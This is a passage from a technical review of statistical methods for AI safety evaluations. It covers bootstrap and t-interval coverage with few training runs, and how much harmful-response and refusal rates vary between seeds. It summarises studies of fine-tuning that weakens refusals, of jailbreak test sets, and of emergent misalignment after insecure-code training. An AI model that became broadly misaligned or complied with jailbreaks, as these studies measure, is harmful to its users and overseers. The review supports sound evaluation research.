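- the leftover noise by (3SP − 2S − 2P + 1)/(SP).

The bootstrap underestimates the run variance because it treats the three observed runs as if they were the whole population. Three numbers always lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. The ordinary sample variance corrects for this by dividing by S − 1, but the bootstrap in effect divides by S.

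The table applies the multipliers to the running example, with a run standard deviation of 3 points and the prompt variance divided as before. Prompt effects common to both arms cancel, so the variance of the arm-by-prompt effects replaces the prompt variance.

| Source of variation | True contribution | Multiplier | Average bootstrap contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 6.00 | 0.67 | 4.00 |
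| Arm-by-prompt effects | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Run-by-prompt effects and response noise | 1.50 | 2.33 | 3.49 |
| Total | 8.25 | | 8.24 |

The totals agree almost perfectly, but only because two errors happen to cancel with these numbers. The bootstrap misses a third of the run variance and more than doubles the leftover noise. With 4,000 prompts there is much less noise to double, so the average bootstrap variance is 4.4 when the true variance is 6.2. A larger test set again makes the interval more misleading, although the effect is much smaller for the crossed bootstrap than for the prompt bootstrap.

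Even an estimate that is correct on average would not guarantee 95% coverage, because with three runs per arm it varies greatly from study to study. Some studies get three similar runs in each arm and report intervals that are far too narrow. If the differences are roughly normal, the crossed bootstrap's interval covers the procedure-level effect in about 93% of studies with 400 prompts and about 84% with 4,000. The prompt bootstrap's interval covers it in 69% and 29% of studies, respectively.

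With only three runs, the bootstrap also has few distinct resamples to draw. There are 27 ordered ways to draw three runs with replacement, but only 10 distinct combinations. All three runs appear in 6 of the 27 draws, and 3 of the 27 repeat a single run three times. With two arms of three runs each, about 21% of resamples have at least one arm made up of copies of a single run.

With two runs per arm, the method nearly breaks down, as Knopov and Shvai show for the case where prompt noise is negligible. In each arm, a quarter of the draws contain the lower run twice, and another quarter contain the higher run twice. One imitation study in 16 therefore compares the highest run of the first arm with the lowest run of the second, and another one in 16 does the reverse. Since 1/16 is more than 2.5%, the "95%" interval runs from the smallest to the largest difference between a run in one arm and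 a run in the other. This interval contains zero only when the ranges of the two arms overlap. If the two procedures are equally safe, the six ways to divide four ranked runs between two arms are equally likely, and the ranges overlap in four of them, so the coverage is 67%.

The bootstrap p-value has a similar weakness. If all three intervention runs are safer than all three baseline runs, every resample of the runs favours the intervention, and the p-value is practically zero when prompt noise is small. But if the intervention did nothing, the three safest of the six runs would still all land in the intervention arm by chance one time in 20, so the order of the runs alone can't give a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

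### Coverage in simulations

Sellam and colleagues proved that the Multi-Bootstrap becomes accurate as the numbers of seeds and test examples grow together. They used 25 seeds per arm in their gender-bias test case, but we can infer little from their theorem about the method's accuracy with three seeds. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2018), in *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering*, proved a more general result of the same type. Their simulations suggest that the pigeonhole bootstrap may work very well even when the smaller side of the table has only five rows or columns.

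Knopov and Shvai tested numbers of runs that machine-learning researchers use in practice. They simulated scores from two training methods on the task of telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. In the main simulations, the two methods were equally good, with an average AUROC of 0.6, and every run used the same test set of 2,000 familiar and 2,000 unfamiliar images. The correlation between two runs' scores on the same image was 0.8, within the range of 0.79 to 0.92 that they had measured in real image models. For each setting, they simulated 1,000 studies and counted how often each type of interval contained the true difference of zero.

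| Standard deviation between runs | Interval | 2 runs per arm | 5 to 8 runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (large) | Images only | about 53% | about 53% |
| 0.01 (large) | Runs and images | 83.5% | 94–95% |
| 0.005 (medium) | Runs and images | 96–99% | 96–99% |
| 0.002 (small) | Runs and images | 98–100% | 98–100% |

The image-only bootstrap, the counterpart of the prompt bootstrap, had coverage near 53% however many runs the team averaged, because extra runs narrowed the interval as fast as they reduced the true error. The two shrank at the same rate because the simulation had no arm-by-prompt effects. The running example has these effects, and extra runs do not reduce them, so going from 3 to 10 runs per arm there would raise the prompt bootstrap's coverage from 69% to about 78%, still far below 95%.

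The intervals that resampled both runs and images behaved as expected from McCullagh's multipliers. They were too wide when runs differed little, because the tripled noise dominated, and too narrow when there were few runs and they differed a lot. Coverage also depended on the correlation between runs. When Knopov and Shvai set the correlation to 0.5, coverage was 91.2% with two runs per arm. At 0.95, which leaves less image noise to compensate for the missing run variance, coverage was 72.5% with two runs per arm and only 89.7% with five. Five runs are therefore enough in some cases but not all, which qualifies the encouraging result from Davezies and colleagues.

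The scores were artificial and the settings came from image models, so the percentages don't carry over directly to harmful-response rates, but the pattern should because it follows from the variance formulas. For three or fewer runs per arm, Knopov and Shvai recommend a t interval calculated from the runs' scores instead of the bootstrap.

### Treating each run as one observation

A t interval treats each run's harmful-response rate on the 400 prompts as one observation. Suppose the baseline runs in the example had rates of 23%, 20% and 17%, and the intervention runs had rates of 18%, 15% and 12%. The averages are still 20% and 15%. Each arm has a sample variance of 9, so the standard error of the difference is √(9/3 + 9/3) = 2.45 points, and the t statistic is 5/2.45 = 2.04.

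The standard error is estimated from only six runs and may be too low, so the interval and p-value should come from the t distribution, which accounts for that uncertainty. Its critical value depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about the spread. Each arm of three runs supplies two, for a total of four, which gives a critical value of 2.78. If the standard error were known, the critical value would be 1.96 and 2.04 would be just significant. With 2.78, the interval runs from −11.8 to +1.8, and the p-value is about 0.11. A bootstrap of the same six runs, with the prompts held fixed, gives an interval from −9 to −1, which wrongly suggests a clear result.

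A paired analysis needs a larger critical value because it has fewer degrees of freedom. Suppose the six runs came from three shared base checkpoints, and the differences within the pairs were −8, −5 and −2 points. The standard error of their mean is 3/√3 = 1.73, well below the unpaired 2.45. But three differences give only two degrees of freedom, so the critical value is 4.30. The interval runs from −12.5 to +2.5, slightly wider than the unpaired one. With so few runs, pairing helps only if it removes a large part of the variation.

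The t interval also assumes that run effects are roughly normal. When Knopov and Shvai simulated skewed and heavy-tailed run effects instead, the false-positive rate of their t-based tests never exceeded 5.3%. They warn, however, that the tests are no longer robust when a small share of runs goes badly wrong. If one run in 20 produced a very unsafe model, 74% of studies with six runs would contain no such model, and neither the average nor the standard error would reflect that risk.

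Permutation tests do not assume normality. If the intervention has no effect, all 20 ways of dividing the six rates between the arms are equally likely. The researcher calculates the difference between the arms for each division and counts how many differences are at least as large as the observed 5 points in either direction. Here there are four, including the observed one, so the exact p-value is 4/20 = 0.20. For paired runs, the researcher instead uses a sign-flip test, reversing the signs of the pairs' differences in every possible combination and counting how many of the resulting averages are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

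These tests are valid with few runs, but they have little or no power, so they seldom detect a real effect. Three pairs allow only eight patterns of signs, so even if the intervention does better in every pair, the two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. The table shows how quickly this improves with more pairs.

| Runs per arm | Critical t, paired | Critical t, unpaired | Smallest sign-flip p | Smallest permutation p |
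|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 4.30 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3.18 | 2.45 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 2.57 | 2.23 | 0.031 | 0.002 |

*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which compares ways of training models on long-term records from individual residents and households, faced this limit with five paired seeds. The paper notes that a two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a sign-flip test on ranks, could not have reached p = 0.05 even if all five seeds had agreed, so it used a bootstrap of seeds and participants instead. For one comparison of households, averaging over the seeds before resampling gave an interval from +0.0004 to +0.0075. Resampling the seeds as well widened it to −0.0031 to +0.0128, and the paper reports a null result. With five seeds, a bootstrap recovers on average only four fifths of the variance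 between runs, so where variation between seeds dominates, even the wider interval is likely to be somewhat too narrow.

Economists have the same problem when their data come from only a few states or schools. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that the usual tests for such data can produce far too many false positives, and they recommend a wild cluster bootstrap in most cases. This method keeps every run and randomises the signs of the runs' deviations from the average. In the worked case, the average of all six rates is 17.5%, which is the best estimate for both arms if the intervention does nothing. The baseline runs deviate from it by +5.5, +2.5 and −0.5 points, and the intervention runs by +0.5, −2.5 and −5.5. The researcher goes through all 64 combinations of keeping or reversing these signs, adding the resulting deviations to 17.5 and recalculating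 the t statistic each time. Eight combinations give a t statistic at least as far from zero as the original 2.04, so the p-value is 8/64, or 0.125, close to the 0.11 from the t test.

### Mixed and hierarchical models

A mixed model estimates all the variance components together from the full table of labels. It can handle complications that a t test on six averages can't, such as missing responses, prompt families or several judges. But it still estimates run variance from only six runs. If those runs happen to have similar rates, the model may estimate the run variance as zero and treat all the differences between them as prompt noise. With the noise assumed in the example, this would happen in about 6% of studies if the true run standard deviation were 3 points, and in about 40% if it were 1 point. The model's interval would then be hardly wider than a prompt interval.

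A hierarchical Bayesian model avoids a zero estimate of the run variance by combining the data with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the team believed about that variance before the study. With few runs, the choice of prior can decide the outcome. Suppose the analysis of the six models in the worked case uses a standard type of prior (a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution) that carries as much weight as the data, which have four degrees of freedom. If the prior is centred on a run standard deviation of about 1 point, the 95% interval is −9.2 to −0.8, which supports a clear reduction in harm. If it is centred on 5 points, the interval is −12.8 to +2.8, which leaves the result uncertain.

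With 20 runs per arm and the same averages and spread, the two priors would give almost the same intervals, from −6.8 to −3.2 and from −7.1 to −2.9. Sensitivity to the prior when there are few runs is a reason to justify the prior, but it need not rule the method out. A team that has retrained similar models many times has evidence about how much they vary, and a hierarchical model is the natural way to use it. A team without such evidence should choose the prior before seeing the results and show how the interval changes under other reasonable priors.

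### Putting the prompts back

The t test, the permutation tests and the wild cluster bootstrap all hold the 400 prompts fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty in the procedure-level effect that comes from the choice of prompts. Knopov and Shvai explain that if the intervention happens to work unusually well on the chosen prompts, it does so in every run, so the spread between runs doesn't reflect this error.

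McCullagh's subtraction formula can restore the missing part. In the worked case, the variance is 2.45² = 6 when calculated from the runs and 1.5² = 2.25 when calculated from the prompts. Both figures include the 1.5 contributed by run-by-prompt effects and response noise, so subtracting it once gives a total of 6 + 2.25 − 1.5 = 6.75. The standard error rises from 2.45 to 2.60. If the team keeps the critical value of 2.78, the interval becomes −12.2 to +2.2. The table compares the results for the same six runs.

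| Analysis | Sources of chance included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt bootstrap | Prompts | −7.9 to −2.1 |
| Bootstrap of runs | Runs | −9.0 to −1.0 |
| Crossed bootstrap | Runs and prompts | about −10.3 to +0.3 |
| t interval | Runs | −11.8 to +1.8 (p = 0.11) |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | Runs | p = 0.125 |
| Permutation test | Runs | p = 0.20 |
| t interval with prompt variance added | Runs and prompts | −12.2 to +2.2 |

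Leaving out the arm-by-prompt effects lowers coverage only slightly here. With a run standard deviation of 3 points, the ordinary t interval covers the procedure-level effect about 94% of the time with 400 prompts and about 95% with 4,000. Coverage falls further when the prompts come from a few families. If the 400 prompts came from 40 templates, and the intervention worked equally well on all ten prompts from a template, the arm-by-prompt contribution would be ten times larger and coverage would fall to about 88%. In that case, the team needs an analysis that includes the templates.

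A published interval can be too narrow when it rests on few runs, as a driving study shows. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated drivers with and without an extra reward from a model that compares images with text. They measured the share of drives with a catastrophe, defined as an accumulated collision cost more than four times the allowed budget. Their intervals resample the training seeds in each arm and leave the test drives fixed. On the easiest roads, with three seeds per arm, the extra reward raised the catastrophe rate from 14.0% to 32.7%, an increase with an interval of 5.3 to 35.3 points. Correcting for the missing third of the variance and using the t distribution would widen this to roughly −7 to +45, so the apparent harm is uncertain. On the hardest roads, with ten seeds per arm, the rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, with an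 interval for the change of −21.8 to −3.2 points. The same correction gives about −23 to −2, which still excludes zero. Tetteh and Fleming nevertheless call the size of this effect imprecise, because a second set of models trained with the same settings had a catastrophe rate 8.2 points away from the first.

*The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* uses a stricter rule, accepting a claim only if the crossed bootstrap and a t interval with two degrees of freedom agree. The t interval guards against the bootstrap's overconfidence with few seeds, and the bootstrap accounts for variation across test sentences, which the t interval holds fixed. The drawback is that only large or very consistent effects pass. With three pairs of runs, a 5-point reduction in harmful responses would pass the t interval test only if the standard deviation of the three differences were below about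 2 points.

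## Retraining experiments: how far safety scores move between seeds

The worked examples so far use an assumed standard deviation of 3 points for harmful-response rates across runs of the same procedure. Several teams have measured the real spread by repeating training and changing only the seed. Most of their estimates for refusals and harmful responses lie between about 1 and 4 points, depending on the training method and which stage the team repeated.

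### Five repeats of the same fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can weaken the model's refusals even when the dataset contains nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how repeatable measurements of this damage are. They fine-tuned two small public models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, each with 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They ran each of the four combinations of model and dataset five times with different seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They gave every checkpoint the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test covering 44 types of risk, and used a judge model to measure the share of requests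 the checkpoint fulfilled.

Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four combinations with every seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, so a team that trained a single model could have reported either figure.

Five draws from a normal distribution span 2.33 standard deviations on average, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. Some of this variation comes from response sampling, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 prompts and a score near 0.78, sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points, so the variation between training runs has a standard deviation of about 3.3 points or more. But the 9-point range was the widest of 40 (four combinations,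 five checkpoints and two temperatures), so the typical spread was smaller.

Seeds mattered most when the effect under study was small. The Llama models were somewhat more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the two ranges overlapped so much that a team with one model might have concluded the opposite. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the same questions instead of the datasets' answers, the five models were far less harmful, a difference large enough to stand out clearly.

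Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca with five seeds through OpenAI's online service. On average, the fine-tuned models were safer than the original, but their safety also varied widely between seeds. OpenAI appears to add safety measures during or after fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show how much of this variation came from the training.

### Pretraining seeds and post-training seeds

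All of Fraser and colleagues' runs for a given model started from the same pretrained weights. Measuring how much variation a new pretraining run would add requires pretraining the same model several times. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used DataDecide, a public collection of small models that covers 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of training text and the choices made in filtering and mixing it. For each recipe, DataDecide has three models with a billion parameters each, pretrained with different seeds. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

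The test used 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. Each model gave 20 responses to every prompt, and the judge model WildGuard labelled them. A model's score was the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals, averaged over the prompts. Chang and colleagues divided the variance of these scores across the 150 models into three parts.

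| Source | Share of the variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

About half of the variance therefore came from repeating training on the same data. The intervals are too wide to rank the three sources with confidence, but each source clearly contributed.

A single model's score estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. The recipe averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the error from using one model was about as large as the spread among recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages.

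With three separately pretrained base models per recipe, each post-trained once, the standard error falls from 3.44 points to 3.44/√3, or 1.99. If the recipe averages and the errors are both normally distributed, the expected share of comparisons that put two recipes in the wrong order is arctan(error standard deviation/recipe standard deviation)/π. This gives 25% for one model per recipe, close to the observed figure, and 16% for three.

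Dividing the 3.44 points according to the variance shares gives roughly 2.7 points from the base model and 2.1 from the post-training seed. The running example assumed similar values, with a total of 3 points and two thirds of the run variance coming from the base checkpoint (here it is 63%).

These figures depend on WildGuard, a judge that often misses refusals in responses to jailbreak prompts. Its labels gave an average score of 52.8%, and an audit of them lowered the estimate to 27.8%. The effect on the spread between runs depends on the pattern of the errors. If WildGuard mislabels the same share of refusals in every model, the true scores are further apart than the measured ones, and the standard error rises from 3.44 points to about 5.3. If it mislabels the same share of apparent non-refusals in every model, the standard error falls to about 1.8. The 23.4% reversal rate would stay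 the same in both cases, because each kind of error multiplies all the differences by the same factor. An error rate that varied between models would be a bigger problem, because it would look like a difference between training runs.

### Which prompts draw harmful answers

Two models with the same average score can fail on different prompts. Chang and colleagues therefore calculated each model's non-refusal rate on every prompt and correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from estimating each rate with only 20 responses. The correlation averaged 0.984 for models with the same base model but different post-training seeds, 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models from different recipes.

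A correlation of 0.984 means that only about 1.6% of the variation between prompts in a model's rates is specific to its post-training run. The figure rises to about 19% with a new pretraining run, and only to 22% when the recipe changes as well. The recipe thus strongly affected how often a model failed but had very little effect on which prompts it failed on. Both can be true because a recipe that raises the rate on every prompt by 5 points leaves the correlations unchanged.

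The pattern held in each of the 25 recipes and after Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data used in post-training. It also held when two members of the team labelled 1,200 responses from four models without knowing which model had produced them. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for models that shared a base, with an interval from 0.036 to 0.294. With the judge's labels for the same responses, it was 0.203 higher, so the pattern is not an artifact of the judge, though the judge's labels may overstate its size.

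Most of these prompt-level differences cancel in an average over hundreds of varied prompts, but they matter much more for claims about particular kinds of prompt. Some of the test prompts came from 91 templates, with 5 to 24 prompts each. The template with the most non-refusals was the same for both models in 67% of pairs with the same base, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 points in one model, the order reversed in the second model in 25.3% of comparisons across pretraining runs, against 2.2% across post-training seeds. A team that wants to say which requests a training method handles badly therefore needs several pretraining runs, even if the method's average rate is fairly stable.

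### Which stage a team has to repeat

To support a claim about a pretraining method, a team needs to pretrain more than one model per arm. Suppose it pretrains only one per arm and post-trains each three times. With the variances from the 150 models (7.4 squared points for the base model and 4.4 for post-training), each arm's rate has a variance of 7.4 + 4.4/3 = 8.9, so the difference between the arms has a standard error of √(2 × 8.9) = 4.2 points from training alone. But the three copies in each arm share a base model, so the spread between them reflects only the post-training variance, and the team would calculate a standard error of 1.7 points. Pretraining three models per arm and post-training each once would take the same amount of post-training but reduce the true standard error to 2.8 points, which the team could estimate from the spread between runs.

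For a post-training intervention, both arms can share their base models. With the variances measured in the running example, the prompt interval would then cover the procedure-level effect about 80% of the time, compared with 64% if every run had its own pretraining. Both figures depend on the assumption that the intervention works equally well on every base model.

That assumption can fail even for base models that look alike in tests. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took a partly pretrained copy of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, and continued its pretraining in two branches. One branch used general web text and the other used safety-related text. Each was trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text), about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. After the same supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers,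 the branches' refusal rates differed by about one point. Both branches then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The pairs concerned general helpfulness, and the training weakened refusals as a side effect. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch.

The branches were trained on different text, as well as with different seeds. The result therefore shows that a base model can change the effect of later training, but not that two seeds of one recipe would differ by as much. The design also resembles the one with a single base model per arm, because the three seeds in each branch varied fine-tuning, DPO and evaluation but not the final part of pretraining. Lu and colleagues partly made up for this by repeating the comparison on Pythia-1B, another open model, where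 the losses were 25.3 and 10.5 points.

### Running the same seed twice

A seed does not fully determine the model that a long training run produces. Graphics processors do many additions in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. Because computers round the result of each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total, and these differences can grow as training continues.

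Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their base models twice more with its original seed, keeping exactly the same initial weights and data order. After post-training, models from any two of these three pretraining runs had an average per-prompt correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base. Repeating the seed therefore made models only slightly more alike than using a new seed did. In two further runs, the team copied only the initial weights or only the data order, and neither had a detectable effect on the correlation.

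The variation that remains with a fixed seed belongs in an estimate of how much runs differ, because anyone who later applies the same procedure will also face it. It therefore does not invalidate the other retraining experiments. But it makes a published seed a poor substitute for published weights when other researchers want to test the same model. It also means that two arms with the same pretraining seed are not well matched, which agrees with Knopov and Shvai's results for image classifiers.

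The evidence on same-seed reruns comes from one base model and is about which prompts it fails on. Average harmful-response rates could behave differently, as they did for the data recipes.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Lu and colleagues' experiment also suggests that some training methods give more variable results than others. With DPO, the drop in refusals across the three runs in each branch had a standard deviation of 0.8 points for the web branch and 0.1 for the safety branch. Lu and colleagues then replaced DPO with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries several answers to a problem and training favours those with above-average rewards. They rewarded correct arithmetic, and refusals again declined as a side effect. The standard deviations were 2.8 and 3.3 points, respectively.

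Three runs are too few to establish this difference. In the web branch, the variance was 12 times larger with GRPO, but the variances of two samples of three from the same normal distribution would differ by at least that factor about 15% of the time.

Matching the runs by seed helped in only one of Lu and colleagues' two comparisons. With GRPO, the difference between the two branches averaged 10.8 points, and its standard deviation across the three seeds was only 1.0. This implies a correlation of about 0.96 between the branches, so a seed that greatly reduced refusals in one branch did the same in the other. With DPO, the standard deviation of the difference was 0.9 points, no lower than the web branch's 0.8. One possible explanation for the GRPO result, which three pairs can't confirm, is that both branches began with nearly the same weights and were trained fairly briefly, so the shared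 random choices still had similar effects.

Three seeds were enough to establish the DPO effect of 8.2 points, with a paired t interval of 6.0 to 10.4. When Lu and colleagues added the same amount of safety text at a later stage, after the model had already trained on ten times as much, the benefit averaged 3.0 points with a standard deviation of 4.5. That gives an interval from about −8 to +14, so three seeds were too few to establish a benefit.

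The smallest spread in a larger model comes from Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*. They started from a version of Qwen3-14B that refused only 12% of 100 harmful prompts. They ran the same reinforcement learning from human feedback five times, changing only the random state. The five resulting models refused 13%, 14%, 15%, 15% and 16% of the prompts, a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

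The reinforcement learning hardly changed the refusal rate, so the runs had little room to differ. In the same paper, supervised fine-tuning raised the same starting model's refusal rate to 86%. Glass and colleagues concluded that variation between runs was small relative to the effects they report. The five repeats support this for reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning changed the model much more, so its results could also vary more between runs.

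Researchers often report such standard deviations without saying how uncertain they are. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate with three runs, and 0.60 to 2.9 times the estimate with five. The table applies these factors to the results of Lu and colleagues and of Glass and colleagues, and an approximate version to the 150 models of Chang and colleagues.

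| Score | Training repeated | Runs | Standard deviation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refusal rate, 25 recipes | Pretraining and post-training | 150 | 3.4 | 3.0 to 4.1 |
| Refusal lost, web branch | Fine-tuning and DPO | 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 to 5.0 |
| Refusal lost, safety branch | Fine-tuning and DPO | 3 | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.6 |
| Refusal lost, web branch | GRPO | 3 | 2.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
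| Refusal lost, safety branch | GRPO | 3 | 3.3 | 1.7 to 20.7 |
| Refusal rate, Qwen3-14B | Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 5 | 1.1 | 0.7 to 3.3 |

Only the first estimate is precise, and it applies to one family of small models and one judge. The result for Qwen3-14B is compatible with the 3 points assumed in the running example, although its best estimate is much lower. Similar scores in three runs are therefore weak evidence that a team can leave run variation out of its analysis.

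The direction of an effect can also differ between runs. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two rewards for reinforcement learning, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, with three seeds each. The outcome measures how far the model's behaviour depends on its stated reasoning. With the accuracy reward, the three runs scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and each result was statistically significant when tested within its own run. With the faithfulness reward, the scores were +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The average was higher with the faithfulness reward (0.084 against 0.029), but the difference of 0.056 is about as large as its standard error of 0.054, calculated from the variation between runs.

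### Larger models

Chang and colleagues tested models only up to a billion parameters because DataDecide has no repeated pretraining runs above that size. For one recipe, they also tested models with 150 million and 300 million parameters. The gap between the correlations for models that share a base and models that don't was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. Three sizes this small are a weak basis for predicting the gap in models hundreds of times larger. For larger models, the available experiments repeat only fine-tuning, not pretraining.

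The largest retraining experiments concern emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after a developer fine-tunes a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model once on secure code and once on insecure code, then repeated both with a second seed. Each trained model completed 240 unrelated sentences three times, and a judge scored the completions from 0 to 10. The effect is the difference in average score between the secure and insecure versions, signed so that a positive number means the insecure code made the model worse.

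| Model | Parameters | Effect with first seed | Effect with second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three more showed one with the second seed alone. The study would have found emergent misalignment in two models if it had used only the first seed, and in five if it had used only the second. The other seven models showed no consistent effect.

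A result that is significant with one seed and not with the other does not by itself prove that the seeds differ. The effect sizes are more informative. Pooled over the five models, the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.66 on the ten-point scale, including some noise from the sampled completions. That is large compared with an effect of 1 point but small compared with the effects in DeepSeek-V3.1, even though that model had the widest gap between seeds. Its effect was clear with either seed because the effect was large, not because the model's size made its results more repeatable.

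The seed also changed when a developer should stop training. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which a model had learned to write insecure code but was not yet significantly misaligned in general. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a developer who chose a stopping point from the first run would have stopped the second too late.

Retraining a large model with a different seed can change some measures much more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports on fine-tuning a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. The variation in accuracy between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or method that the paper tested. The paper estimates that detecting an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 seeds per arm, which implies a standard deviation between runs of roughly 5 points if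 the calculation used the conventional 80% chance of detecting the effect. But all three seeds produced a model that always reasoned in Greek, and the length of its reasoning barely changed. Because the 5-point figure describes accuracy, it can't be used to estimate how much a harmful-response rate varies between seeds.

Some apparent differences between runs are noise from scoring each run on too few responses. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. They varied the learning-rate schedule, which controls how much the weights change at each step, rather than the seed. They looked for runs that had learned the advice at least as well as others but remained better aligned. The largest such gap in alignment shrank steadily as they evaluated more responses. A team that scores each run on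 a small sample will likewise overestimate the variation between its runs, unless it separately estimates the noise from prompts and responses and subtracts it.

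## Experiments on prompt sets, repeated responses and judges

The prompt interval in the running example, −7.9 to −2.1, covers the checkpoint-level effect 95% of the time only if the 400 prompts are independent draws from the population the team cares about. Researchers often choose prompts deliberately, write them in groups or reuse them in several tests, and the labels depend on one judge. Any of these can make the interval too narrow or centre it on the wrong value, even if the team only wants to compare the existing checkpoints.

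### Prompts chosen for a reason

Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, measured it on two sets of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on 8 questions they had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had pre-registered, or recorded before seeing the results. No bootstrap of the 8 questions could reveal this gap, because every resample contains only those questions. Asking each one a thousand times would only make the 20% estimate more precise.

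Selected questions can show that a behaviour exists, but not how common it is. They also change how large an intervention's effect appears. For example, an intervention that halved the misalignment rate on every question would lower it by 10 percentage points on the first set and 3 on the second. Nadaf therefore reports every rate with the set of questions used to measure it.

Two models can also have the same rate on a small prompt set but differ on other prompts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested the resulting models on Betley and colleagues' 8 questions and on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models whose rates on the 8 questions were within 5 points of each other often had very different profiles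 across the eight behaviours. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may come from the training seed.

Prompt selection biases a comparison most when a team screens prompts with one of the models it is comparing. Suppose the intervention has no effect, and every request has a 20% chance of drawing a harmful response from any checkpoint. A team tries 2,000 requests on a baseline checkpoint and keeps the 400 or so that drew a harmful response. If it reuses those responses in the comparison, the baseline rate is 100% and the intervention rate is about 20%. The prompt interval for this false 80-point improvement would be only about 8 points wide.

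Collecting new baseline responses removes the error in this simple case. But real checkpoints are weak on different prompts, and the screening selects those on which the checkpoint used for screening is weak. A second checkpoint would look safer on these prompts even if the two were equally safe overall. Chang and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that this bias would be small for checkpoints that share a base model and larger for those that don't.

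### Prompt families

For tests whose prompts come in families, Miller brought a remedy from the social sciences to language-model evaluation, the clustered standard error. For n prompts, it adds an extra term to the ordinary variance:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × the sum, over all ordered pairs of different prompts in the same family, of the product of their distances from the overall average

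If prompts in a family tend to score high or low together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products cancel and the ordinary standard error is right. For families of equal size m, with correlation ρ between two scores in the same family, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each mathematics problem in ten languages. The last column below gives estimates of ρ, calculated by inverting the formula using Miller's ratios and assuming that the families in each test are equal in size.

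| Test | Questions | Families | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
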